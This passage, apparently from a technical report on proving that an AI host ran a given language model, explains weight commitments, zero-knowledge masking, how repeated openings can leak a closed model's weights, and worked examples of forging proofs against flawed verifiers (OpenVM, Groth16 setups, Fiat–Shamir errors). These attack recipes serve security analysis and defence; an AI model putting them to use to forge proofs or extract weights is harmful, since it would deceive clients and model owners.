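The result concerns one-hot lookups in the style of the Shout protocol. The prover represents each lookup as a list with a 1 at the chosen row and zeros elsewhere, like the lists that Sable uses to select experts. The work per lookup depends on which rows the prover reads, not on their contents, so a symmetric function's table takes as much work per lookup as a random table of the same size. Structure can reduce the work of handling the table itself, but the prover does that only once per proof.

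The remaining way to save work is to use narrower addresses, which identify a row with fewer bits. Jo used them to reduce the prover's time without changing any output.

Sable uses LogUp, which is outside this family, but something similar seems to hold, since each lookup adds one fraction to the tree whatever function the table contains. The once-per-proof work is also a small part of the total. The 16,384-token proof has about 10,000 lookups for every row of the table.

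Structure is still useful despite Jo's result, because it can change which lookups the prover needs. The prover can split an exponential's input into digits only because the exponential of a sum is a product. This split replaces one wide lookup address with several narrow ones. Qu and colleagues approximate GELU, another smooth activation, with piecewise polynomials, so they need range checks but no table of the function. The square activations in SafetyNets need no lookups to evaluate, but they restrict which models the system can prove.

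## Committing to the weights and keeping them secret

Every sumcheck on a weight matrix ends with a claim such as B(4, 3) = 16, which the verifier can't check directly because it doesn't have B. The prover needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove a single value of the matrix's extension without sending the matrix. A plain hash of the weight file would not help, because checking anything against it means hashing the whole file again.

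A polynomial commitment has three operations. Commit turns the table of weights into a short commitment C. Open takes a point and returns the polynomial's value at that point, with a proof. Check takes C, the point, the value and the proof, and accepts or rejects. The publisher commits once, when it releases the model, and the host opens the commitment at new random points for every reply.

The commitment is binding if no efficient prover can open it to two different values at the same point. It is hiding if it reveals nothing else about the table. Soundness needs only binding, and Sable's commitment is binding but not hiding.

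### Commitments from elliptic curves

One can disguise a number as a point on an elliptic curve. The disguise is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and anyone can add disguised numbers together. On some curves, an operation called a pairing also lets anyone check one multiplication between disguised numbers.

Suppose the committed polynomial is f(X) = X² + 3, and a setup phase has published the disguised powers of a secret number s. The prover combines them into a disguised f(s), which is the commitment. To show that f(2) = 7, the prover divides f(X) − 7 = X² − 4 by X − 2 and sends the quotient, X + 2, evaluated at s and disguised. The verifier uses the pairing to check that f(s) − 7 = (s − 2)(s + 2). If s is 10, this is 96 = 8·12, though the verifier sees none of these numbers. A false claim that f(2) = 8 fails because X² − 5 is not divisible by X − 2.

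Anyone who knows s can forge a proof. Modulo 101, 8·75 equals 95, which is f(10) − 8, so a disguised 75 would pass as proof of the false claim that f(2) = 8. Whoever runs the setup must therefore destroy s. If the host ran it alone, clients would have to trust the party they want to check. In a setup ceremony, many participants each mix in a secret, and s stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes theirs.

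Designers can reduce or avoid this burden. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses public parameters that are universal, so one set serves many circuits, and updatable, so later participants can add their own randomness. *NanoZK* needs no trusted setup and uses no pairings. It relies only on the difficulty of undoing the disguise, known as the discrete logarithm problem. Its proofs are still short, but verification takes longer as the model grows. Checking one attention proof took 13 milliseconds at a width of 16 and 3.4 seconds at a width of 256.

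A prover with a large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and forge openings in either kind of scheme. The curve also determines the field. Solberg notes that zkLLM and zkGPT calculate modulo primes of about 255 bits. Wrap-around is rarely a problem in such a large field, but each element fills eight 32-bit machine words, and multiplying two elements can take 64 word multiplications, whereas Sable's field needs very few.

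### Commitments from hashes

Sable and FlashProve do not use curves. Their method works on the small table with 5 at position 0 and 6 at position 1. The table's extension is 5 + X, which equals 9 at X = 4. All calculations are modulo 101.

1. **Encode.** The prover uses the entries as the coefficients of 5 + 6X and evaluates this at 1, −1, 10 and −10. The results, 11, 100, 65 and 46, form a Reed–Solomon codeword, and each of them is a symbol.
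2. **Hash.** The prover hashes the pair (11, 100), hashes the pair (65, 46), and hashes the two results together. The last hash is the commitment. Such a tree of hashes is called a Merkle tree, and the pairs at the bottom are its leaves.
3. **Fold.** Each pair is enough to recover the value at 4. Half the sum of the second pair is 111/2 = 5. Half its difference, divided by 10, is 19/20 = 6, since 20·6 = 120 leaves 19. The extension at 4 is then −3·5 + 4·6 = 9, and the first pair gives the same answer.
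4. **Query.** The verifier picks a pair at random, say the second. The prover sends 65, 46 and the hash of the first pair, and the verifier recomputes the top hash and the fold.

With a longer table, folding every pair gives a new codeword of half the length, and the prover repeats this until one number is left. The prover commits to each codeword before it learns the next challenge, and the verifier checks at random positions that each codeword follows from the previous one. The challenges must be fresh, so they can't be the coordinates of the point in the claim. BaseFold, the scheme Sable uses, runs a sumcheck alongside the folding to connect the challenges to that point.

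The encoding makes random checks effective. If the prover hashed the raw weights, a change to one weight in eight million would escape almost every check. In Sable's code, the codewords of any two different tables differ in more than half of their positions, so each random check has more than a 50% chance of catching the change.

| | Pairing | Discrete logarithm without pairing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
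| Secret randomness in the setup | Usually | No | No |
| Size of the field's prime | About 255 bits | About 255 bits | 31 bits in Sable |
| Proof | Shortest | Short | Long |
| A large quantum computer could forge openings | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Hash-based proofs are long because they include, for every query, the queried symbols and a path of hashes up the tree. Systems for large models have used them anyway because they allow fast arithmetic in small fields.

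### How Sable would leak a closed model

Each query reveals part of the codeword, and each revealed symbol gives a linear equation in the weights. The symbol 65, for example, shows that the first entry plus ten times the second is 65. Sable commits to the weights once and queries the same codeword in every proof, so the equations accumulate.

Solberg calculates how long a closed model would last. A column of 2²³ weights, about 8.4 million, has a codeword of 2²⁴ symbols, and Sable stores these in 2²² leaves of four. Each proof opens 153 leaves of the column at random. After T proofs, the expected fraction of leaves that nobody has seen is about e^(−153T/2²²). Any half of the symbols determine the whole column, so the weights are exposed once this fraction falls to 1/2:

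T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000

If no leaf were opened twice, 13,700 proofs would be enough, but later proofs increasingly open leaves that earlier ones have already shown. Every proof opens all the columns, so the columns all become recoverable at about the same time. At Solberg's 92.5 seconds per proof for a text of 4,096 tokens, one GPU would produce 19,000 proofs in about 20 days. The clients would have to pool their proofs, or one of them could buy enough.

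Stopping at 18,000 proofs would not be safe either. A symbol carries about 31 bits and a weight only about 8, so in principle roughly a quarter as many symbols could determine the weights, although finding the weights would then be much harder than solving linear equations.

The sumcheck messages also leak information. In the two-by-two example, the verifier learns from the claim B(4, 3) = 16 that 6b₀₀ − 9b₀₁ − 8b₁₀ + 12b₁₁ = 16, where the b's are the secret weights. Three more independent equations would reveal the matrix. A batched proof also exposes values from the run of every sequence in the batch, so Solberg warns against batching requests from different clients, who could learn about each other's prompts.

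### Hiding the symbols and the messages

The prover can keep the symbols from revealing the weights by adding random coefficients to the polynomial it encodes. Suppose that in 5 + 6X only the 5 is a weight, w, and the 6 is a random number t that the prover added. A verifier who sees the symbol 65 at position 10 learns that w + 10t = 65. Exactly one t fits each possible w, and every t was equally likely, so the verifier learns nothing about the weight. With a thousand random coefficients in a column, the verifier could see any thousand symbols and still learn nothing about the weights.

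An unsalted hash lets anyone test a guess about what was hashed. Someone with a leaked weight file could confirm that it is the real one, and someone who guessed the wording of a hidden system prompt could check whether they were right. The prover therefore adds a random salt to each leaf before hashing it.

The prover must mask its sumcheck messages to keep the weights secret. In the two-by-two example, the prover sent 40 + 18X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 100. To mask it, the prover first commits to a random polynomial, say 7 + 30X + 55X², and announces that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 99. The verifier replies with a random multiplier, say 2. The prover then sends the original polynomial plus twice the mask, which is 54 + 78X + 11X² modulo 101. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 100 + 2·99. The values are 54 and 42, and both sums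 equal 96 modulo 101. Since the mask was random, the coefficients reveal nothing beyond this sum. The verifier must choose the multiplier after the prover has committed to the mask, or a cheating prover could choose a mask that cancels the error in a false sum.

The values at the end of the sumcheck, such as the 16, must also stay hidden, so the proof has to show that they satisfy the verifier's final check without revealing them. Solberg writes that the changes Sable would need include adding random symbols, salting leaves, masking messages and revealing fewer totals from the lookup trees. Each technique is standard, but nobody has yet analysed them together in a prover that works through the model layer by layer.

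### Why FlashProve's commitment runs out

Random coefficients protect only as many symbols as there are random coefficients. If a second proof opens position 1 of the small codeword, the verifier also learns that w + t = 11. Subtracting this from w + 10t = 65 gives 9t = 54, so t is 6 and the weight is 5.

Song proves that this problem affects every hash-based commitment that repeatedly opens the same codeword publicly. Adding a fresh mask for each proof doesn't solve it, because the verifier must still read the original symbols at the positions it queries to check that the masked codeword came from the committed weights.

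According to Solberg, FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. This is probably for the reason Song describes, that each batch uses up some of the randomness and the developer has to stop before it runs out. At 24 requests per batch, the limit allows about 16.5 million requests. A batch takes about 221 seconds on one H100 GPU, so a single GPU would reach the limit in almost five years and a thousand GPUs would reach it in 42 hours.

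The developer can then publish a new commitment with new randomness. The client has to know that the new commitment contains the same weights, since the developer could otherwise use the change to switch models. A one-time zero-knowledge proof would show that the weights are the same. Sable's plain commitment never needs replacing, because an open model has no secret weights to protect.

Song identifies two ways to remove the limit. One is a commitment that the prover can re-randomize for every proof without changing the committed data. Some elliptic-curve schemes allow this because adding a random blinding term to a commitment gives a new commitment to the same data.

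FlashProve-Next adopts the other approach, which is never to show the symbols. The random positions are public, but the symbols and their hash paths become private inputs to a further proof that they match the commitment. Each proof has its own fresh randomness, so the number of proofs doesn't matter. But the prover must also prove hash computations and store about 32 bytes of codeword per weight, or 64 with the data for rounding tolerances. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is one or two terabytes.

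### How much work secrecy adds

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as plain inference. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable. FlashProve hides the weights and Sable does not, so secrecy may nearly double the work.

*VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It presents a method for adding zero-knowledge to existing hash-based proof systems. On a computation with 2²⁹ recorded values in a 31-bit field, the method increased the prover's time by about 3%, the verifier's time by 22% and the proof's size by 12%. If the same 3% applied to Sable, its overhead would rise only to between 42 and 52 times.

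Dalal and Hemo, in an article also called *VEIL*, compare it with the two older methods. The first is to rewrite every component of the proof system to be zero-knowledge, which makes the code hard to maintain. The second is to leave the system unchanged and add a wrapper, which proves in zero-knowledge that the system's verifier would have accepted. The wrapper has to prove all the hashes that the verifier computes, and these are awkward to express in field arithmetic. SP1, a general-purpose proof system from their company, Succinct, uses a wrapper based on elliptic curves, so the final proof is vulnerable to quantum attack even though the system inside it uses hashes.

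VEIL wraps only part of the proof, leaving the hashed codewords outside the wrapper and protecting them with random symbols. Dalal and colleagues have the prover mask the remaining messages, which are pure field arithmetic, with a random vector and give a small zero-knowledge proof that the unmasked messages would have passed the verifier's checks. These messages are few compared with the recorded values. Sable's proofs, for instance, use about a million challenges, while its record of a 16,384-token text has about 600 billion values.

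Dalal and colleagues also had the AI model Claude write machine-checkable versions of VEIL's main theorems. This revealed an error, which Dalal describes in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The VEIL paper had claimed that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, like the square root protocol, but its simulated and real transcripts have very slightly different probabilities. The discrepancy makes no difference in practice.

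The 3% figure comes from a prototype, on a record about 1,100 times smaller than Sable's for 16,384 tokens. The difference in size is a minor concern, because in theory the added fraction shrinks as the computation grows. Reuse of the weight commitment is a bigger problem. VEIL saves work by leaving the hashed codewords outside the wrapper, but Song shows that such a codeword loses its secrecy when many proofs open it. Random symbols protect the values recorded during a run well, because those values get a new commitment each time. The weights would still need a limit like FlashProve's, or hidden openings like Song's.

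A full wrapper, which Solberg plans for Sable, would avoid the limit because clients would never see the symbols. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million runs of the hash function's core step, and Solberg's circuit proves each in 2.8 microseconds. The total is about 12 seconds, or 13% of the time for the main proof. The true figure will be higher, because this estimate leaves out the commitment to the wrapper's own data and the rest of the verifier's work.

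Even so, neither estimate comes close to doubling the work, so most of the gap between Sable and FlashProve probably has other causes. The two overheads use different baselines. Solberg measures Sable's overhead against Sable's own integer engine, which reads prompts 2.7 times more slowly than an FP8 model. A slower baseline makes the ratio smaller, and that difference alone could account for the gap. Solberg also finds that, per weight used and per token, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on dense models, with secrecy included.

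### What remains visible

Zero-knowledge protects the witness, but most systems leave the model's architecture in the public statement. The verifier has to know which equations to check, and these depend on the number of layers, their widths and the type of attention. A *NanoZK* proof chains together separate proofs for each layer, so anyone can count the layers. Song's design hides such details by padding everything to public upper limits, but its current settings for dense models still reveal the rough dimensions.

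A proof's size and timing can also leak information. If long hidden reasoning makes a proof larger or later, a client can measure the difference, so Song requires that size, arrival time and queueing not depend on secrets. Clients can still see when the commitment changes, so they could tell that a company had replaced its hidden system prompt on a certain day, but not what the new prompt contains.

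None of this hides the client's prompt from the host, which has to read it to run the model. *NanoZK* can keep the prompt from an outside auditor, but hiding it from the host requires other techniques, such as computing on encrypted data. *NanoZK*'s guarantee also excludes side channels, so the proof does not stop weights from leaking through the power use or timing of the host's hardware.

Clients can also learn about the model by querying it, and a proof that fixes the sampling randomness can make this easier. In Sable, the client knows everything that goes into the seed, so it can calculate the number u that selected the first token of a reply. If the first candidate's probability is 50%, a client that only counts replies can estimate it to within about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 requests. A client that also knows u for each request can find the value at which the model switches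 from the first candidate to the second, which narrows the estimate to within about 0.1 points after the same number of requests. This reveals nothing new about an open model, but a zero-knowledge version of Sable that proved the same statement would still let clients do it to a secret one. Song's sampling rule prevents clients from calculating u by also using the host's nonce and a secret key, which the host commits to in advance.

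## Checking that false outputs are rejected

Running the verifier on an honest proof doesn't show that it would reject a false one, because a broken verifier accepts honest proofs too. A serious flaw can go unnoticed through years of normal use. Confidence in soundness has to come from the mathematical bound and from checks that the software implements the protocol correctly.

### What 103 bits means

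Cryptographers often state a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ as 103 bits of security. In Sable, 2⁻¹⁰³ is an upper limit on the chance that a single challenge lets a false claim pass. In the two-by-two matrix product, a false polynomial passed at 2 of the 101 possible challenges. Each challenge in a real proof also gives a cheating prover a chance to pass, but a far smaller one. Solberg's main error terms are as follows.

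| How a false claim could survive | Chance per attempt | Counting proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| Random position checks miss the error | 2⁻⁷³·⁴ | 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ |
| A false table lookup passes | 2⁻⁹²·⁹ | 2⁻¹⁰³·⁹ |
| A false copy of a key passes | 2⁻⁹³ | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ |
| One round of sumcheck fails | 2⁻¹¹⁹·⁷ | – |
| Combining the committed columns hides an error | 2⁻¹⁶³·⁶ | – |

Proof of work increases the computation needed for each attempt to cheat. Before the prover learns which positions the verifier will check, it has to solve a hash puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ (a billion) tries. An honest prover solves it once, but a cheating prover has to solve it again for every new set of positions. Without the puzzle, a cheating prover that computed 2⁶⁴ hashes could succeed with probability up to about one in 700, instead of one in hundreds of billions. A smaller puzzle, which takes about 2,000 tries, protects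 the lookups.

The figure of 2⁻¹⁰³ is the largest term in the table, not the sum. A proof for 4,096 tokens has about 510,000 challenges. If each had the error of a sumcheck round, the errors would add up to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰·⁷, and adding the other terms would bring the total to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Solberg uses the largest term because the bound already multiplies it by the number of hash computations. The Fiat–Shamir transform requires at least one hash computation per challenge, so this multiplication covers all the challenges.

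Song instead reports soundness as the error that remains after retries, which is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ for a host that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. Solberg's formula gives 2⁻³⁹·⁴ for the same number of attempts, so "103 bits" and "40 bits" describe almost the same resistance to guessing. But Sable's bound applies if even one token is wrong, while Song's default bound applies only if at least half of the computation or of the generated tokens are bad. Lowering that threshold to one tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and roughly 6.6 times as much proving.

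### Proven and conjectured proximity bounds

The weakest term in the table comes from the random checks on hashed codewords. Any two of Sable's codewords differ in more than half of their positions, but a cheating prover can commit to a list that isn't a codeword, copying some positions from one codeword and the rest from another. This list may differ from each of the two codewords in only about a quarter of the positions, so a random check can miss the error about three times out of four.

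The verifier also checks a random combination of many columns instead of each column separately. Designers therefore need a theorem which says that if the combination is within some distance of a codeword, the columns are too. Each random check then catches anything farther away with a probability of at least that distance. If the theorem holds for larger distances, the verifier needs fewer checks. For a code like Sable's, in which half of the symbols determine the rest, the options are these:

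| Bound | Distance from a codeword | Chance that one check misses | Checks for 73.4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding, proven | 25% | 75% | 177 |
| Johnson bound, proven | 28.3% with Sable's safety margin | 71.7% | 153 |
| Up to capacity, conjectured | almost 50% | just over 50% | about 74 |

The conjecture was attractive because it justified using fewer checks, and each check adds data from every column to the proof. In 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved its strongest form, which covered distances up to 50%, and proposed a weaker version. Their result doesn't by itself let anyone forge a proof, but it removes the justification for the number of checks used in systems that relied on the strongest form.

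Sable uses the Johnson bound, so the disproof doesn't affect it. Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers Sable's exact combination of methods. Sable adds shorter columns partway through the folding and commits to only every second fold. Solberg instead applies known theorems one step at a time. The resulting error, 2⁻¹⁶³·⁶, is about 60 bits smaller than the error of the random checks, so a modest miscalculation would not matter, but this margin would not help if one of the steps were invalid.

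### Equations with a second solution

These bounds limit the probability that a cheating prover passes verification without a solution to the equations. If the equations themselves have a solution with a wrong output, the prover can use it to pass without relying on chance.

Sable's normalization step, which writes a row's sum of squares as a power of four times a number between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, shows how this can happen. For a sum of 130,050, the correct answer is 4 · 32,512, with a remainder of 2. Small sums need a negative power, so the prover multiplies them instead of dividing. Modulo Sable's prime, p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433, multiplying gives 130,050 a second answer:

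130,050 · 2¹⁴ = 2,130,739,200 = p + 32,767

The remainder modulo p is 32,767, which is in the permitted range. A cheating prover could claim that the sum of squares is 32,767/2¹⁴, or about 2, which would make the normalized row about 255 times too large.

Sable prevents this with one more range check, which requires every sum the prover multiplies to be below 2¹⁶. The product then stays below 2³⁰ and can't reach p. The check never affects an honest prover, who only multiplies sums below 2¹⁴. When Solberg removed the check from both the prover and the verifier, a forged proof passed.

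Solberg found a similar flaw while developing Sable. In steps where rescaling can multiply a value, an early version checked the size of the result but not the size of the input, and a randomized search found wrong results that passed. This case occurs with ordinary text. In a sample from WikiText-2, 1.7% of the rows in two of the affected steps needed such a multiplication.

Solberg now proves that both sides of every equation stay below 2³⁰·⁹, about 6% below p, with one exception that has its own limit. This small margin is enough because the bound is exact. Small changes to the model's number formats can still break the bound. For example, raising the largest allowed shift from 14 to 15 in the router that selects experts would let a forged score pass.

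To show that a value comes from a certain row, the prover can commit to the value's position in binary and evaluate the row's extension there. The proof must then check that each committed bit is 0 or 1. Without that check, a prover given the row (5, 6), whose extension is 5 + X, could set X = 4 and get 9, which isn't in the row. It could get any other value the same way. Requiring b(1 − b) = 0 for each bit b prevents this, since b = 4 gives 4 · (−3) = −12.

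Limiting the number of lookups in one LogUp sum also prevents a second solution, in which a false lookup is repeated p times so that the copies add up to zero. For 16,384 tokens, p copies would be only 0.3% of all the lookups. Sable therefore needs to split the lookups into more than 600 batches, and the prover must assign each lookup to a batch before it learns the challenge.

OpenVM, a general-purpose system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, had a missing check of this kind. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-46669. It was in a library for programs that check pairings, the operation behind many elliptic-curve proofs. A full pairing check raises a number f to a very large power to see whether the result is 1. To save work, the library instead let the prover supply two numbers, c and u, and checked that f · u = c^λ for a fixed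 exponent λ.

The shortcut is valid only if u belongs to a particular smaller field. OpenVM checked that c wasn't zero but never checked u. A cheating prover could therefore choose c = 1 and u = 1/f, which satisfies the equation for every f. For example, if f = 7 modulo 101, then u = 29, because 7 · 29 leaves remainder 1. Any program that used the library to verify pairing-based proofs would have accepted forged ones, even though the underlying proof system was sound. An AI auditing tool found the flaw after more than nine and a half hours, and people confirmed it. Version 1.6.0 fixed it by checking that three coefficients of u are zero.

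### A setup with a missing step

Faulty public parameters can let a proof system accept false outputs even when the equations are correct. Groth16, a widely used SNARK with very short proofs, needs a two-phase setup, and the second phase is specific to the computation. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two projects that skipped the second phase.

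The setup produces four numbers, α, β, γ and δ, and publishes them only in disguised form. A proof consists of three disguised numbers, A, B and C. The verifier computes X from the public statement and uses pairings to check that

A · B = α · β + X · γ + C · δ

The software used by both projects sets γ and δ to the same placeholder until the second phase of the setup makes δ different from γ. If the setup stops before that phase, anyone can forge a proof by copying A = α and B = β from the public parameters and choosing C = −X, so that the last two terms cancel. If α is 3, β is 5, γ and δ are both 1, and X is 7, the check becomes 15 = 15 + 7 − 7. This works for any statement, true or false. After a complete setup, C would have to be −X · γ/δ, which a forger can't compute from the disguised values.

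Foom, a blockchain lottery, had this flaw in 2026, and friendly hackers withdrew about $1.4 million before a thief could. Veil Protocol, a payment service unrelated to the VEIL method for adding zero-knowledge, had the same flaw. An attacker forged 29 withdrawals in one transaction and took its entire balance of 2.9 ether. Honest proofs had worked normally in both services. zkSecurity, which audits such software, calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits.

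Sable and FlashProve have no secret setup, so this failure can't happen to them. But they depend much more heavily on the Fiat–Shamir transform, which has also led to flaws.

### Challenges from a hash function

The prover must hash its messages in the right order. Suppose a programmer implementing the non-interactive square root protocol forgot to hash the prover's squares, and hashed only N and x. Someone trying to prove falsely that 6 is a square modulo 77 could then compute every challenge in advance and choose each square to suit it, sending 25 when the challenge is 0 and 6 when it is 1. The false proof would pass every round, and honest proofs would still work.

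In June 2025, zkSecurity found a mistake in how the Solana blockchain's program for checking confidential transfers handled challenges that the prover generates. The flaw could have let attackers manipulate the transfers undetected. Sable avoids such problems by hashing the statement, then every commitment, the lookup counts and the batch assignments, before deriving the lookup challenges. The prover leaves only the final openings out of the hash, which is safe because no challenge follows them.

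Even with a correct transcript, soundness depends on the random-oracle model, which assumes that the hash behaves like a truly random function. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a standard argument based on GKR, whereas earlier examples had used protocols built to fail. Given any particular hash function, they could construct a computation for which the argument accepts a false result. The computation evaluates the hash itself, so it can calculate a challenge in advance and produce an error that is zero at that point.

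The attacker therefore has to choose or alter the computation. One proposed fix is to use a hash too complex for the computation to evaluate, and another is to exclude computations that contain the hash. A host using Sable has little opportunity to carry out the attack, because the registry fixes the model's structure and constants. Anyone can also check the weights of an open model. The developer of a closed model chooses its weights, but would have to hide the hash computation inside an ordinary language model. Solberg's planned wrapper has to evaluate Sable's hash to check a Sable proof. Unless the wrapper uses a different hash for its own challenges, neither fix is available, and users would have to rely on its circuit being public and fixed.

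Sable also uses its hash function, BLAKE3, in a sequential mode that is not standardized. Solberg chose this mode because it needs only one run of the hash's core function to derive a challenge, and cites a theorem that such constructions are safe if the core function behaves ideally.

Recent cryptographic discoveries have not directly changed these assumptions. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but wrote that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. One of these standards builds signatures from ordinary hash functions, which is mildly reassuring for hash-based proofs, although the standard doesn't use BLAKE3. The statement offers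 no similar reassurance about proof systems based on elliptic curves, because NIST created the post-quantum standards to replace elliptic-curve and similar cryptography.

### Testing with forged proofs

Developers can also attack their own verifiers. Solberg's tests use small models, such as one with two layers. Some of the tests change each message of an honest proof in turn. These are fairly easy to pass, because a random change usually breaks several equations at once.

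Other tests are more demanding because they forge a false but consistent computation, updating everything that depends on the false values. One gives a row of queries or keys a scale that is far too large, which changes every token the small model generates. Sable rejects this forgery, but would have accepted it with a simpler form of the same equation, in which terms can exceed p. Song reports that FlashProve-Next rejected all 14 cheating attempts in a set of tests. Such tests cover only the attacks their developers thought of.

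The rescaling flaw that Solberg found and fixed before releasing Sable is a published soundness bug in a system for proving inference. The flaws in OpenVM, Foom, Veil and Solana were in other kinds of software, but this doesn't show that inference systems are safer. According to ezkl's *Security* page, nobody has audited that tool, and missing equations could let false proofs pass. Attackers also have less reason to study a proof about a chatbot's reply than to study a contract that holds a million dollars.

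People have often found simple mistakes when they looked for them. zkSecurity describes a 2019 bug in a popular circuit library, where a programmer had typed "=" instead of "<==". The program still computed the right value, but the proof contained no equation for that value, so a cheating prover could substitute any other. An attacker could have used this to empty Tornado Cash, a large payment-privacy service.

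### What machine-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's developers went further than testing and proved the completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge of its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

This verifier is slow, so clients would normally use a faster one written in C++. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. A client could run both on an important proof.

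The developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions match the paper. A correct theorem may also cover less than a client expects. For example, FlashProve's default proof certifies one token after a window of text, and checking in Lean cannot extend it to the whole reply.

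FlashProve's prover isn't formally verified, but this doesn't weaken soundness, which has to hold against any prover, including a malicious one. A bug in the prover could break completeness or secrecy. For instance, if the prover reused random numbers, it could reveal the weights, just as reusing r revealed the secret 10 in the square root protocol.

Song's work on FlashProve-Next includes 28 Lean modules, which cover parts of the soundness argument and versions of the verifier. Song also labels each technical claim as machine-checked, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or still open, which makes it easier to see what a soundness claim depends on. Sable's protocol has no machine-checked proof yet, and Solberg lists one as future work.

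Shared libraries could reduce the work. *ArkLib* describes a Lean library for verifying sumcheck, polynomial commitments, the Fiat–Shamir transform and FRI, the folding test that underlies many hash-based commitments. Math Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol* gives a complete security proof of FRI with concrete error bounds. An AI system wrote all the Lean statements and proofs. Sable would still need a proof for its own way of combining columns of different lengths.

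Other tools translate Rust programs into Lean, where developers can prove that the code matches its specification. Such proofs would address the gap between the protocol and the running code. Of the three systems, only FlashProve-Next has a verifier written in Rust. FlashProve's fast verifier is in C++, and much of Sable's is in Python.

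## Why proving takes more work than running the model

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove inference on a 4,096-token text, about 50 times as long as the 1.86 seconds Solberg's serving engine takes to process the text on the same GPU. Almost all the arithmetic in inference is matrix multiplication, which sumcheck can prove with little extra work. Most of the proving time goes into the steps between the matrix multiplications, although those steps take very little time when the model runs without a proof.

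### Multiply-adds and lookups

Inference consists mainly of multiply-adds, in which the GPU multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. For each token, a layer of Qwen2.5-32B uses 63 million of them for the attention weight matrices. The MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, has three matrices of 5,120 by 27,648 and uses another 425 million. Over 64 layers and 4,096 tokens, the total is about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds.

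The proof for the same text makes 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups, or one for about every 1,200 multiply-adds. The ratio varies between parts of the model. Each of the MLP's 27,648 hidden units takes two dot products of 5,120 terms and then contributes to 5,120 outputs, so it uses 15,360 multiply-adds. Its proof takes six lookups, two for each of three steps:

- rounding the first dot product and applying SiLU
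- rounding the second dot product
- multiplying the two results and rounding again

That is 2,560 multiply-adds per lookup. A softmax weight takes only 256, half to compute the score and half to apply the weight to a value vector. Normalization needs lookups but has hardly any multiply-adds, so it also lowers the average number of multiply-adds per lookup.

Proving the products with the weight matrices takes about 42 billion multiplications, one for each of the 31 billion weights and one for each of the 11 billion activations they multiply. Computing the products takes about 3,000 times as many multiply-adds. The prover also has to run the model to get the values it proves, and it does this three times to save memory. Each run takes about 42 milliseconds per layer, so the three runs take about 8 seconds, or 9% of the proving time.

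The total proving time divided by the number of lookups is 0.86 nanoseconds. Inference performs about 59,000 multiply-adds in that time. The proof needs one lookup for every 1,200 multiply-adds, so it takes about 50 times as long as inference.

### Time by phase and by operation

Solberg timed Sable's phases, which start with committing to the model's values and end with opening the commitments. The timed proofs had eight layers instead of 64. The GPU counts as busy whenever it is running any program.

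| Phase | Time per layer, 4,096 tokens | GPU busy | Time per layer, 16,384 tokens | GPU busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | 0.26 s | 69% | 1.22 s | 86% |
| Proving the layers | 1.01 s | 88% | 4.18 s | 96% |
| Final openings | 0.30 s | 57% | 1.10 s | 75% |

No single operation takes up most of the proving phase at 4,096 tokens. In a slightly earlier version, this phase took 0.90 seconds per layer. Preparing data outside the sumchecks, which includes running the layer again, took 268 milliseconds. The lookups and checks took 133 milliseconds for the MLP and 119 milliseconds for softmax. Reducing the claims about committed data to single points took 100 milliseconds.

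Softmax can take a much larger share in other systems. In *zkLLMPoT*, it accounts for 56–64% of the proving time for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, on texts of only 512 tokens. The matrix products with weights take 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59. These totals are sums of separate timings for each operation, so a complete proof might take longer. The softmax share is probably larger because the protocol needs several lookups per score, while Sable needs one, and because it also covers the nearly half of the score matrix that Sable skips.

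### Recording every intermediate value

Most intermediate values exist only briefly during inference. Solberg's serving engine, for example, never writes out the full table of attention scores. The prover has to commit to the softmax weights, which make up 22 billion of the 83 billion values it records from the run. (The total of 117 billion committed values also includes 34 billion weights, which the publisher encoded in advance.)

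The recorded values take up about 330 GB at four bytes each. The Reed–Solomon code doubles this, so the prover has to hash about 660 GB for a text that would fit in a 20 KB file.

GPUs encode and hash quickly. At 16,384 tokens, encoding takes 298 milliseconds per layer in the final phase, and hashing takes 71. If the commitment phase takes as long for the same work, encoding and hashing make up about 11% of the total. The prover must also read the committed values again later to prove claims about them, so each additional value lengthens several phases.

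### Arithmetic in a larger field

The recorded values are numbers modulo a 31-bit prime, but the sumcheck challenges come from the extension field, whose elements each consist of four such numbers. If the challenges came from the smaller field, a false claim could pass one of Sable's most complex rounds, which use polynomials of degree up to 19, with probability about one in 110 million.

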